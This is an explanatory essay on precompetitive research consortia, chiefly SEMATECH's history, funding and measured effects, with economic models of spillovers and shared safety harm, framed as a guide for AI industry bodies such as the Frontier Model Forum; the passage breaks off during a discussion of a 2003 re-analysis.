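# Precompetitive research consortia in semiconductors, aviation and pharmaceuticals as models for AI

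## Why rivals pay for research together

A research consortium is a group of organisations, often rivals, that jointly fund and direct research. American chipmakers formed one of the best-known in 1987. Since then, drug companies, airlines and aircraft makers have set up bodies to share research or safety data while still competing for customers. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body that works on the safety of the most capable AI models. Whether the older consortia are a useful guide to what such a body can achieve depends on why competitors pay for research together, which economists can explain fairly well.

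### Where companies draw the line

The shared work is usually called precompetitive research. Rivals are willing to share the results because they compete on what they build with them. For example, two drug companies may both want to know which gene drives a disease, while competing to develop a drug that treats it.

The definition sounds as if nature had sorted research into two bins. It hasn't. Contreras and Vertinsky (2016), in *Pre-Competition*, collected the ways in which drug companies and American health agencies use the word. They found no single accepted definition, and a trend towards treating the boundary as "an industry choice rather than an objective standard". (American antitrust law does not recognise the category at all.)

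The SNP Consortium shows how carefully rivals can separate the research they share from the products they compete on. Ten of the world's largest drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, set it up in 1999 to map single-letter differences in human DNA, which researchers use as markers to look for genetic causes of disease. Each company reportedly put in $3 million. The founders wanted to stop anyone from patenting the markers, so their contracts barred the academic researchers from seeking patents, and the consortium published every marker without giving members early access. It also filed patent applications that it never meant to see granted, so that patent examiners would find the markers on file and reject later claims. Members could still patent any test or medicine they developed with the map.

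The line between precompetitive and competitive research has moved since. At a workshop summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Requisites for Successful Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011), Aidan Power, a vice president at Pfizer, said that a few years earlier his company would have considered the chemistry and quality of its products competitive, but that even these might now be open to joint work. Contreras and Vertinsky describe a proposal to make everything precompetitive up to and including Phase II clinical trials, the mid-stage tests of a drug in patients.

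The members of SEMATECH, a semiconductor consortium founded in 1987, began with joint projects to improve their manufacturing processes. In the second year they turned instead to projects with their equipment and materials suppliers. According to *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998), they did this mainly because they did not want to show each other process technology on which their market success depended. The suppliers then started to worry that their own secrets would leak. This is a general hazard of joint research, because the tools that companies in one industry can safely share may be the products that companies in another industry sell.

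Airlines used to keep the recordings of their own flights to themselves. In 2007, a number of American carriers began to agree to pool these same recordings. Under their agreements, an organisation that does not compete with the airlines holds the records and removes the airline's name.

### Spillovers, free-riding and paying twice

A firm that pays for research rarely keeps all of the benefit. Engineers change jobs, competitors take products apart, and suppliers carry what they learned from one customer to the next. Economists call the benefit that reaches other firms without payment a spillover. *Sematech* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) estimates that most production knowledge in chipmaking stays inside the firm that gains it, but that a significant fraction reaches others.

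Because of spillovers, some research that would benefit the whole industry is not worth funding for any single firm, which would pay the full cost but get only part of the return. Each firm would also rather free-ride, using the shared results without contributing to their cost. So one reason to cooperate is to commit every firm to funding work that none would fund alone.

Chipmakers reached this conclusion after individual firms had paid to lead the industry's moves to larger silicon wafers. Manufacturers make chips on these round wafers and occasionally move to a larger size, which yields more chips per wafer but requires new equipment. Intel led the move from 100mm to 150mm wafers, and IBM led the next one, to 200mm. The leader bought or made the test wafers, subsidised the equipment makers and guaranteed orders. Representatives of both companies told Ham and colleagues that leading had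 cost more than early access was worth. Intel needed two years longer than it had expected to reach full production in its first 150mm factory. Developing the tools for 300mm wafers looked likely to cost more than $10 billion, against roughly $1 billion for the 200mm generation, and no firm volunteered to lead.

Thirteen chipmakers from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan formed a consortium instead, and ten Japanese firms formed another. Members of the international group each paid about $2 million for the first 18 months, which is very little next to $10 billion. The group tested tools but did not directly fund their development, so much of the cooperation consisted of reaching agreement among members. The 200mm generation had ended up with ten different systems for carrying wafers around a factory, and the two consortia agreed to accept two for 300mm.

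The other reason to cooperate, and probably the more common one, is to avoid paying for duplicate research. Rivals often work on the same problem at the same time in secret, and each pays the full cost of solving it. William Spencer, a former chairman of SEMATECH, gave an example in the Institute of Medicine's *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011). One engineer arrived at the joint laboratory with orders from her company to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". It soon turned out that the companies had been working separately on the same problems.

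A consortium member can save a lot even if most of the joint research is useless to it. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, calculate this for a consortium like SEMATECH, with 14 members that each pay 1% of their sales. If the members are of equal size, each gets access to research worth 14% of its own sales. A member that would otherwise have done only a tenth of this work in-house saves 1.4% of its sales for an outlay of 1%. If a government matches the dues dollar for dollar, as the American government did, the saving doubles to 2.8%. The scheme still needs a minimum payment, because without one each firm would contribute very little and rely on research the others paid for.

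If firms join a consortium to fund neglected work, which Irwin and Klenow call the commitment hypothesis, their total research spending should rise. If they join to avoid duplicating each other's research (the sharing hypothesis), it should fall. Irwin and Klenow argued that a government has reason to subsidise a consortium under the commitment hypothesis but not under the sharing hypothesis, because firms already have a private incentive to save money.

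### A model with two firms

The standard formal treatment is d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product at a price P = a − bQ, where Q is their total output, so the price falls as they sell more. Firm i makes each unit at a cost of

A − xᵢ − βxⱼ

Here A is the cost before any research, xᵢ is the firm's own research and xⱼ is its rival's. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the spillover: the fraction of the rival's research that benefits firm i for free. Research at level x costs γx²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The firms choose their research first and their output afterwards, and they always compete on output. What varies is whether each picks its research to suit itself or the two set it jointly to maximise their combined profit. The resulting research per firm is

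- acting alone: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- setting research jointly: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The joint figure is the larger one exactly when 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, that is, when β is above one half.

That threshold arises because a firm's own cost affects its output twice as much as its rival's cost does. In this kind of competition, a firm's output is (a − 2 × own cost + rival's cost) / 3b. One unit of research by firm 1 lowers firm 2's cost by β, which helps firm 2 with a weight of 2β. It also lowers firm 1's cost by 1, which makes firm 1 a tougher competitor and hurts firm 2 with a weight of 1. The net effect on firm 2 is proportional to 2β − 1. A firm acting alone ignores this effect, but two firms deciding jointly take it into account, so they do more research if it is positive and less if it is negative.

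This example uses a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2. The rows on costs, output and profit follow from the same equations.

| | β = 0.2, alone | β = 0.2, jointly | β = 0.8, alone | β = 0.8, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research per firm | 2.63 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 3.13 |
| Fall in each firm's unit cost | 3.16 | 1.90 | 3.16 | 5.63 |
| Total output | 8.77 | 7.94 | 8.77 | 10.42 |
| Profit per firm | 12.3 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 17.4 |

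When spillovers are large, firms that cooperate do more research, which lowers their costs and gives buyers more of the product at a lower price. When spillovers are small, the firms cut back on research under the agreement and buyers pay more. Profits rise in both cases, so an outsider can't tell which one applies from the rivals' willingness to cooperate.

It also matters that the firms cooperate only on research. If they also set output together, at β = 0.8 research rises further, to 3.78 per firm, but total output falls to 8.40, less than buyers got without any cooperation.

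There is some reason to expect the spillover rate, β, to be above the threshold in precompetitive research. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) pointed out in an erratum that β tends to be higher for generic research than for product development because firms find it harder to keep the results to themselves. They added that the contract between the firms can also change β, which is 1 in a fully integrated laboratory where everyone sees and uses everything.

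When firms share all their results (β = 1), each has a reason to free-ride on the other's research. If the two firms set their research jointly, each does 4.00 units and unit costs fall by 8. If each decides for itself how much to contribute, each does only 1.43 units and unit costs fall by 2.86, less than the 3.16 they achieved working alone at β = 0.2. A consortium that shares results without binding its members to contribute can therefore be worse than none. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, draw the same conclusion from the wider theoretical literature, which finds that a joint venture raises the research firms can effectively draw on if contributions are binding and lowers it if they are voluntary.

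Flamm and Wang also use this theory against Irwin and Klenow's test. Members may spend less because they duplicate less research or because they have agreed to compete less hard. The two explanations have quite different implications for customers, but spending figures alone cannot distinguish them. In the β = 0.2 columns, research falls from 2.63 to 1.59 because the firms compete less hard, even though cooperation in the model removes no duplicated work.

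D'Aspremont and Jacquemin called their own analysis very partial. Their model has two identical firms, both of which join, and no subsidy, whereas SEMATECH covered only part of its industry, took government money, and left its members free to run private research as well. In a later model, *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, two firms do run joint and private research in parallel. The joint share is between 20% and 80% of the total, and it also rises with spillovers. The exact threshold of one half is specific to the simpler model, but the general finding is still useful. The more a firm's research leaks to its rivals anyway, the stronger the case for letting them plan it together.

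### Accidents and shared harm

The model has a bigger gap for anyone interested in safety. Research in it only lowers production costs, and there are no accidents or other failures.

In the output formula above, anything that raises a rival's cost raises a firm's own sales, so in the model a competitor's misfortune helps the firm. This is sometimes true in practice, as when customers of a company that makes faulty toasters switch to another brand. But a passenger who reads about a crash may put off flying with any airline, and a legislature that responds to the crash will write rules for all of them. This is shared harm, the loss that one firm's accident causes to all firms in its industry through lost trust or new regulation.

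Suppose, in the model, that an accident at firm 2 raises that firm's costs by k and also lowers a, the level of demand for the product, by h. Firm 1's output then changes by (k − h) / 3b. Firm 1 profits from the accident if k is larger than h, but loses if h is larger, which gives it a selfish reason to want its rival to be safe. The outcome depends largely on whether customers and regulators tell the firms apart.

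Sharing is easier in one respect when h is larger. A cost-saving technique is worth more to a firm if its rival doesn't know it, so the firm loses by sharing it and needs some other benefit to make up for the loss. But a rival that doesn't know about a safety finding is a danger to the firm that holds it, so that firm may want to share the finding for nothing in return.

Firms can still free-ride on safety research, though, and the usual remedy of withholding results from those that don't pay no longer works. SEMATECH at first barred equipment makers from selling jointly developed machines to non-members for a year, which gave firms a reason to join and pay. But if a safety body withheld a warning from a firm that hadn't paid, that firm could still have the accident the members fear. The body therefore has to give its results away and find another way to get firms to contribute. The International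 Serious Adverse Events Consortium, which Contreras and Vertinsky also describe, works under this constraint. Drug companies jointly fund its search for genetic markers of dangerous reactions to medicines already on sale, and it releases the markers to the public, including companies that didn't pay.

Shared harm also doesn't make a firm more comfortable reporting its own near-misses, because the reporting firm bears the embarrassment and legal risk while everyone benefits.

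Four consortia show different mixes of these motives. In SEMATECH, which began in 1987, American semiconductor companies shared the development and testing of chipmaking equipment and methods. Through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, airlines, manufacturers and government agencies in the United States have shared safety data and agreed on measures to prevent accidents since 1997. Through the Structural Genomics Consortium, drug companies have shared the cost of basic research on little-studied human proteins since 2003, and the results are open to all and free of patents. In the Innovative Medicines Initiative, which began in 2008, drug companies in Europe contributed staff time, materials and data to joint projects with universities, and the European Union matched their contributions with public money.

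## SEMATECH, 1987–2015: how American chipmakers ran a joint laboratory

In the mid-1970s American companies held about two-thirds of the world market for semiconductor chips and almost all of the market for chipmaking machines. William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH from 1990 to 1997, told the Institute of Medicine's workshop that they had lost the lead in chips by 1985. Japanese firms had overtaken them in memory chips. According to Flamm and Wang, people in both the United States and Japan thought that Japan's VLSI projects, joint research programmes of the late 1970s, had contributed a lot to the Japanese firms' success.

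American chipmakers' problem was manufacturing, not chip design. In the National Academies' *The U.S. Experience*, Gordon Moore of Intel recalled that American firms were moving to each new generation of devices as fast as they could, but were not good at manufacturing them. About 80% to 90% of the wafers that entered an American production line made it to the end, compared with 98% in Japan. With the same equipment, Japanese plants turned out two to three times as many wafers in a given time. So when the American companies set up a joint laboratory, they gave it the job of improving manufacturing.

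The Defense Department had its own worry, which was that American weapons depended on advanced chips that might soon come only from abroad. A task force of its Defense Science Board compared the two countries in 25 semiconductor products and processes. Japanese companies led in 12, American companies led in 5, and the two were about level in 8, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989). (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, is the audit agency of the American Congress, which asked it to review SEMATECH every year.)

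Until then the chip companies had wanted the government only as a customer. Charles Sporck, the head of National Semiconductor, urged them to act together and then lobbied Washington for money. He spent so much time on it that he nearly let his own company fail, Spencer said in MIT Technology Review's *Lessons from Sematech*. The industry's trade association first hoped for 20 to 30 members, who would together pay $125 million a year, matched by taxpayers, Tech Monitor reported at the time. SEMATECH ended up with 14 members and about $100 million a year each from the members and the government. The 14, which included Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments, had about 80% of the country's chipmaking capacity.

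### Dues, lent engineers and a head start

The companies incorporated SEMATECH as a non-profit in August 1987. Its by-laws barred it from selling chips, and its members could do any research independently.

Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales a year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to Irwin and Klenow. The minimum raised the effective rate for firms with sales below $100 million, and the maximum lowered it for those with sales above $1.5 billion. A firm with $20 million in sales would have owed 5%, and one with $3 billion would have owed 0.5%.

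Members signed a binding agreement to pay their dues in full for the first four years, and they had to give two years' notice before leaving. These rules kept members from free-riding on each other's payments, but they did not stop companies that never joined from doing so.

The government paid its half through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Congress limited the Pentagon's power to change the research programme because it wanted industry to lead. But before DARPA released any money in May 1988, it made SEMATECH promise to write a detailed operating plan and to spend at least 20% of the budget on research outside its own facilities, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). After that, DARPA mostly attended meetings and gave advice. Congress had also created an advisory council of business leaders and officials to guide and oversee SEMATECH, but by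 late 1989 the council had never met because the Secretary of Defense had not nominated its seven industry members.

The federal money came as grants. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that this mattered a great deal. A Pentagon procurement contract typically fixes the work and milestones in advance, but SEMATECH only had to draw up a new operating plan each year in consultation with the government. This left it free to change its plans, which it needed to do within two years.

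Representatives of SEMATECH's members filled most of the board, which chose the chief executive. A technical board, also drawn from the members, set research priorities, and smaller panels advised on individual projects. Companies that supplied chipmakers with equipment and materials formed their own association and had one vote on the main board.

SEMATECH chose Austin for its laboratory in January 1988, from a shortlist of twelve sites. The state of Texas, through its university, provided a site with an office building and a warehouse, and converted part of the warehouse into a chip plant, which the consortium dedicated that November.

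About 220 of SEMATECH's roughly 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, for between 6 and 30 months. A company's dues largely determined how many engineers it could send, and in September 1989 the numbers ranged from 3 to 27. These loans were also the main way results got from Austin to the members, because the engineers took home what they had learned. Executives told GAO in a 1991 survey that the technology spread most easily from person to person. To reassure companies that feared losing good people, SEMATECH agreed not to permanently hire anyone on loan without the employer's consent.

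At first, SEMATECH licensed its results only to members for two years, after which any American firm could use them for a nominal royalty. For machines, members had the one-year head start described above. Non-members and toolmakers objected strongly to it, and the consortium suspended it in late 1991. Members kept a right to the first machines, which still put them six to nine months ahead. SEMATECH also ended the two-year exclusive licence. Within a few years, members' private advantage had become much smaller, without a comparable cut in their dues.

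### From processes to machines

The first research plan had three stages, each defined by the width of the lines in a chip's circuits. Thinner lines allow more components on a chip. SEMATECH would first demonstrate manufacturing with lines 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, the technology of the day. It would then help American companies match Japan at 0.5 microns and overtake it at 0.35 microns by the end of 1992.

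Executives from the member companies and their suppliers drew up this plan in 1987. They meant to spend more than 80% of the budget in-house, on building and using a complete factory with two production lines, which would run memory-chip technology from IBM and AT&T. The plan went badly. Moore told the National Academies panel that some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH also had no full-time leader at the outset. Its staff discovered that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a plant at full volume, which is expensive for a laboratory that cannot sell its chips.

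The other obstacle was the members' secrecy about their processes. Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps, and Ham and colleagues explain that engineers often master these steps by experiment rather than from scientific theory, so even repeating them in another factory is difficult. A company that had mastered them therefore had knowledge its rivals would struggle to work out for themselves, and good reason to keep it from the joint laboratory in Austin.

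The members could share some things without trouble. In November 1988 more than 200 of their staff attended a three-day workshop on how SEMATECH had designed and built its clean room, the dust-free space where chips are made. Six companies planned to use the design in their own plants.

SEMATECH changed its programme after an internal study in 1989 found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, a share low enough to threaten the suppliers' survival. By that year four of the world's five largest equipment makers were Japanese, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990). This worried chipmakers because they need to work closely with the companies that make their tools. *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, says that the two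 sides share confidential designs and marketing strategies and test prototype machines early in real production, and that working this closely was a particular problem with foreign suppliers.

SEMATECH shifted much of its spending to projects with equipment makers. Irwin and Klenow cite a report that it spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on these projects in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. GAO gives a somewhat lower figure, 48% of the 1991 budget, for all outside research. The consortium cut spending on equipment for its own production lines from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990. It also dropped the testing and packaging of finished chips.

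Ham and colleagues attribute the change mainly to secrecy, while GAO points to the state of the suppliers. Both explanations are probably right, since secrecy had made the original work difficult and the toolmakers' decline gave the members a shared problem they could discuss. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, also conclude that the original aim of developing next-generation manufacturing technology was hard to achieve.

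GAO thought that a proper study of the suppliers in 1987 would have directed money to the right projects sooner. Instead of a whole production line, SEMATECH could then have built a cheaper plant for testing individual machines. In 1992 SEMATECH was using only about 60% of its plant's capacity.

### Why machines were easier to share

A chipmaker that pays to improve a machine usually can't keep the improvement to itself, because the toolmaker wants to sell the machine to everyone. Its rivals would get the better machine anyway, so the chipmaker gives up little by sharing the cost with them. In the two-firm model's terms, the spillover is high for machines and much lower for the recipes companies use to run them. Members could therefore work together on a furnace in Austin and still compete on how they used it in their own factories.

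The work also removed a lot of duplication, because each chipmaker had been finding out for itself whether a new machine was reliable and what it would cost to run. SEMATECH developed a standard way to calculate the cost of owning a machine and common methods for testing one. It originally planned to test new equipment in a complete production line. Later it tested each machine separately and used computer models to predict its performance in a full line, which according to CSIS gave equally accurate results 25% faster.

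Toolmakers also needed help that had little to do with research. Moore described an industry of many small companies, often dependent on the success of a single machine. SEMATECH taught them quality control and explained what chipmakers would need next. In 1990 its members agreed on guidelines for treating their main suppliers as long-term partners, which meant telling them about company plans and how their machines performed in the factory over time. Of 26 suppliers that GAO interviewed, 23 said relations with the members had improved since then.

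SEMATECH spent about 80% of its research money on projects intended to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*.

The suppliers also feared leaks, so SEMATECH moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites and generally let them own the resulting patents. The members could accept this fairly easily, since their aim was to buy a good machine.

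Shared funding did not guarantee that customers would want the resulting machines, however. SEMATECH invested $75 million in GCA, an American maker of wafer steppers, the machines that project a circuit pattern onto a wafer, but GCA closed anyway. CSIS calls this perhaps the consortium's biggest failure and blames the attempt to build a supply chain from domestic companies alone. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) found that by July 1992 SEMATECH was nevertheless on course to show that it could make state-of-the-art chips with only American equipment. That meant matching Japan in equipment, though the original plan had been to be ahead by then.

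### Distrust, and Spencer's lessons

Telling an engineer to lock her file cabinet made sense for a company with valuable secrets, but GAO reported that many of the secrets turned out to be much the same from one company to the next. Fear of antitrust law had kept companies from comparing notes except at certain conferences. A 1984 law on joint research eased that fear.

Members benefited from comparing their factories anonymously. Each company submitted about 50 measures of its factories' performance and got back a table in which it could recognise only its own figures. SEMATECH called this blind benchmarking. One member found that it was paying more for electricity than any of the others and used the data to negotiate a lower rate. Others learned that they were behind, which rivals would not normally have told them.

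The quality of the people on loan was a harder problem to solve. According to MIT Technology Review, many companies did not send their best people at first, and by 1990 critics were complaining that SEMATECH had achieved little, although a senior engineer told GAO in 1989 that his company had screened seven applicants for each one it sent to Austin for an interview. A company gets the joint results whoever it sends, so it is tempted to keep its best engineers at home, which is another form of free-riding that a rule about dues cannot prevent.

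Robert Noyce, who co-invented the integrated circuit and co-founded Intel, came out of retirement to lead the consortium soon after it began. He died suddenly in 1990, and Spencer, who came from Xerox, took over. Spencer chose the people he wanted from member companies and pressed the companies' chief executives to release them. He recalled that by the next round, top people were competing for places.

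At the Institute of Medicine workshop he called this the most important of his lessons. Good people will join a consortium only if it helps their careers, so their employers have to reward them with a promotion, a bonus or other recognition when they return. Where companies failed to do this, their best engineers tended to leave for competitors, who knew who they were. GAO's interviews support him up to a point. Of 19 engineers who had gone back to their companies in 1990 and 1991, 13 said the posting had been valuable for their careers, and almost all would have accepted it again. But all 19 were still with their employers, so we can't learn much from them about the engineers who had left.

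Spencer's other two lessons were that a consortium needs stable funding and close ties to universities. He thought it essential that SEMATECH had its own place in the President's annual budget, which spared it a yearly fight over funding within the agencies. The university ties, which bring in ideas and recruits, should extend well beyond the nearest university.

Many of the engineers were good but had little experience managing budgets, and several brought pet projects from their companies that were unrelated to SEMATECH's plans. The consortium set up an investment council to stop managers from competing for control of its contracts. It also cut the number of active projects from about 60 in 1990 to 37 in 1992.

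### Who left, and who never joined

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. According to Irwin and Klenow, all three complained that it had abandoned its original purpose of developing processes for more advanced chips and was now giving cash to equipment companies. AT&T gave notice in early 1994 that it might leave too, but Lucent, which inherited its chip business, was still a member in 1998.

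The move to machines gave most members work they could easily share, but it did not serve the companies that left. They had wanted help with processes, which the other members would not give. Companies with higher sales also paid higher dues, even if the programme suited them poorly and so benefited them less.

Smaller firms had a different complaint. T.J. Rodgers, the chief executive of Cypress Semiconductor, called SEMATECH an "exclusive country club" of large chipmakers that was slow to share its technology with anyone else. Executives at Cypress and other small companies said they could not afford the minimum dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. They also had reason to doubt that joining would have given them much say in the research.

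GAO interviewed the heads of ten chipmakers outside the consortium. Most said they had stayed out mainly because of the $1 million minimum dues, and they generally reported little or no benefit to their companies. Yet five of the ten thought SEMATECH was improving the American industry's position at least moderately. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership that would give small firms access to part of the programme, such as its seminars and technical papers. It also reported an objection from the president of the market research firm VLSI Research, who argued that nobody would have a reason to pay full dues if outsiders got much the same benefits as members.

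Almost no American company joined after the founders, even though the number of chip companies grew rapidly. Moore counted this among the consortium's disappointments.

Foreign-owned firms could not join in the early years. In 1988 SEMATECH turned down a Japanese chipmaker with operations in the United States. Irwin and Klenow say it was Hitachi, while Flamm and Wang say it was NEC.

### Life without federal money

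The government had planned to fund SEMATECH for five years. By 1992 the Pentagon wanted to phase out its direct support, although SEMATECH's members wanted it to continue. Tech Monitor reported that DARPA proposed to spend $80 million a year on chip manufacturing research but to divide the money instead of giving it all to SEMATECH. Congress renewed the funding in 1993. In mid-1994, SEMATECH announced that it would soon stop taking government money.

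Moore said that this surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own". It may have been less generous than it looked. Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an unwritten understanding from 1987 that federal money would end after ten years if SEMATECH succeeded. Congress was also becoming more sceptical of programmes that helped particular industries. The payments ended in 1996, by which time the government and the members had each contributed roughly $850 million. (CSIS dates the end of government support to 1993, which is hard to square with the renewal that year.)

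Clark McFadden, the lawyer who introduced the National Academies panel, thought it unlikely that the companies would have formed SEMATECH without the government, because federal involvement created urgency and made most companies feel it was too risky to be left out. David Mowery, an economist at Berkeley, agreed that the public commitment seemed to have helped at the outset, but he asked whether it had to last for eight or nine years, or whether a shorter grant or a long-term loan would have worked as well. Nobody has tested these alternatives, but after 1996 most members valued the established laboratory enough to pay for it themselves.

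SEMATECH's average annual budget fell from about $200 million in 1988–1994 to about $160 million in 1997–1998, according to Ham and colleagues. Half of the earlier budget was public money, so private contributions rose from about $100 million to about $160 million a year. Some of that private money came from abroad.

Foreign companies first entered through a subsidiary that SEMATECH set up for its project on 300mm wafers. In 1998 SEMATECH created a broader subsidiary, International SEMATECH, whose members included Hyundai from South Korea, TSMC from Taiwan, and Philips, Siemens and STMicroelectronics from Europe. No Japanese company joined. Officials in Washington worried that foreign rivals would benefit from ten years of American public money. SEMATECH therefore required the newcomers to obtain written permission before using unpublished data from the federally funded years, and it did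 not guarantee them licences to its patents. SEMATECH and International SEMATECH merged at the beginning of 2000, according to *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors*.

SEMATECH, founded to help American companies compete with foreign ones, had thus become a group of companies from several countries that bought the same machines. This followed from the change of programme in 1989. Toolmakers sell worldwide, and each new generation of tools cost more to develop, so excluding foreign customers made less and less sense.

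### The roadmap

The chip industry also shared its plans through technology roadmaps. A roadmap sets out what chipmakers will need from their tools and materials in each coming generation, and by when, so that hundreds of companies can have the pieces ready at about the same time. The industry had made roadmaps before SEMATECH existed, and the consortium took shape partly through roadmapping workshops. SEMATECH then helped develop the roadmaps of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body. In the early 1990s it set a goal of introducing a new generation of smaller circuits every two years instead of every three, and the industry did so from the middle of the decade.

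The 1999 edition became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. *Will Future Measurement Needs of the Semiconductor Industry Be Met?* counts more than 1,200 contributors to it. Chipmakers supplied 58% of them, equipment and materials companies 21%, and research institutes, universities and consortia 18%. Just over half were from the United States and 18% were from Japan. Japanese engineers helped write the roadmap even though their companies remained outside SEMATECH. A roadmap is easier to share than other work because it describes problems that everyone can see coming and leaves the solutions to each company.

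An industry-wide roadmap can also increase risk, Ham and colleagues warn, because it leads everyone to place the same bet. This happened with 300mm wafers. In late 1997 chipmakers expected high-volume production to begin in 2000, but a year later they expected it in 2002. Circuits had shrunk faster than forecast, which extended the useful life of the older 200mm factories, and a slump had left many companies with plants they could not fill. Toolmakers that had kept to the schedule had spent $25 million or more on each new machine and had almost no one to sell it to, which left them worse off than those that had ignored the schedule. The chipmakers in the international group had lost little because they had left the cost of development to the toolmakers.

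### Albany

SEMATECH later moved from Austin to Albany, New York, where chipmakers and toolmakers already worked together at a state university's nanotechnology centre. There it again combined public and private money, and in 2011 it was setting up a consortium to improve solar panel manufacturing, funded by industry, the Department of Energy and the state. But large members left SEMATECH, and in 2015 SUNY Polytechnic Institute, part of the state university system, absorbed it.

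CSIS attributes the decline to the loss of federal funding. It says the consortium had to shrink, foreign members only partly filled the gap, and SEMATECH could no longer invest enough to stay vigorous. It contrasts this with IMEC, a Belgian research centre for chip technology that still got about a quarter of a much larger budget from public sources after 40 years. The comparison lends some support to CSIS's explanation, but CSIS was arguing for long-term public funding of a new American chip research centre, and SEMATECH lasted almost two decades after federal payments stopped. A consortium that depends on a few large companies is also vulnerable whenever one of them decides it can do the work better alone or elsewhere.

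## What measurement says about SEMATECH and other research consortia

American chipmakers recovered ground against their Japanese rivals after SEMATECH opened, but Irwin and Klenow think other changes at about the same time may explain most of the recovery. The dollar fell, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A trade agreement with Japan reduced foreign competition. The market also shifted from memory chips, which Japanese firms dominated, toward microprocessors. Most people in the industry nonetheless gave SEMATECH some of the credit.

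The timing also weakens the case for giving SEMATECH the main credit for the American industry's recovery. Profits across the industry began to recover in 1988, but SEMATECH did not dedicate its chip plant until November of that year.

A weaker dollar helps every American chipmaker, whether or not it belongs to a consortium, so economists have tried to isolate SEMATECH's effect by comparing its members with other companies.

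### Members and non-members

Irwin and Klenow collected the 1970 to 1993 accounts of 71 American companies whose main business was semiconductors. The sample included only six of SEMATECH's 14 members: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. It left out members such as IBM and AT&T, for which chips were one part of a much larger business.

Under their commitment hypothesis (funding neglected research), members' total research spending should rise by at most the 1% of sales they pay in dues. Under the sharing hypothesis (avoiding duplication), it should fall by

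(28θ − 1)% of sales

Here θ is the amount of its own research a member can drop for each dollar SEMATECH spends. The 28 comes from 14 members paying 1% each, doubled by the government's matching money, and the 1 is the member's own dues.

These are the averages for the two groups. Profit here means sales minus the cost of labour and materials.

| | Members, before 1988 | Members, from 1988 | Others, before 1988 | Others, from 1988 |
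|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, % of sales | 10.5 | 11.4 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| Profit, % of sales | 23.7 | 30.6 | 15.6 | 18.6 |
| Profit, % of assets | 28.3 | 28.1 | 17.6 | 19.0 |
| Investment, % of sales | 17.1 | 15.6 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| Growth in output per worker, % a year | 9.6 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 8.9 |

Research spending rose by 0.9 percentage points among SEMATECH members and by 3.9 points among non-members. The gap suggests that members held back, but the group of companies outside SEMATECH also changed between 1980 and 1990. The newer firms may have been more research-intensive than those they replaced, as young companies often spend heavily on research before they have much to sell.

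Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each company with its own past, controlling for the year, the company's age and its research spending the year before. In their published results, membership lowered total research spending, including dues, by 1.0% to 1.8% of sales. They took 1.4% as representative. The six members had combined sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so the reduction was about $300 million a year, or 9% of all research spending in the sample.

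A cut of 1.4% implies that θ was about 0.09. Each dollar spent in Austin therefore replaced about nine cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14, and the government paid half of that dollar.

Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their total research spending. Of the five that replied, three said it had made no difference and two said it had let them spend less.

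The evidence on profits is harder to interpret. If members were saving on research by sharing it, their profits should have risen immediately by the amount saved, whereas if they were paying for extra research, profits should have dipped first and risen a year or two later. Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership raised profits by 5% to 7% of sales, or 2% to 5% of assets, and considered this broadly consistent with the sharing hypothesis. But 5% to 7% of sales is several times the estimated saving on research, so most of the gain must have had some other cause. Microprocessors are one possible cause, since Intel was among the six.

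Irwin and Klenow found no effect on members' equipment investment that they could distinguish from zero, though better machines should have encouraged members to invest more. They found no distinguishable effect on productivity either. Output per worker grew faster among members, but individual companies' figures vary so much from year to year that the estimates range from −0.4 to +5.8 percentage points, with standard errors of around four points or more.

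Comparing members with nonmembers can miss much of what a consortium achieves. If a better machine helps every American chipmaker equally, members gain nothing relative to nonmembers, and the estimated effect is zero. SEMATECH moved closer to this situation in 1991, when it shortened its members' head start on new machines.

### The 2003 re-examination

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and reran the analysis. They found that many of the 71 companies were poor comparisons for SEMATECH's members. Twelve were not directly involved in producing chips, and eleven made only simple parts such as single transistors. All six members belonged to a group of eleven manufacturers that made a broad range of chips.

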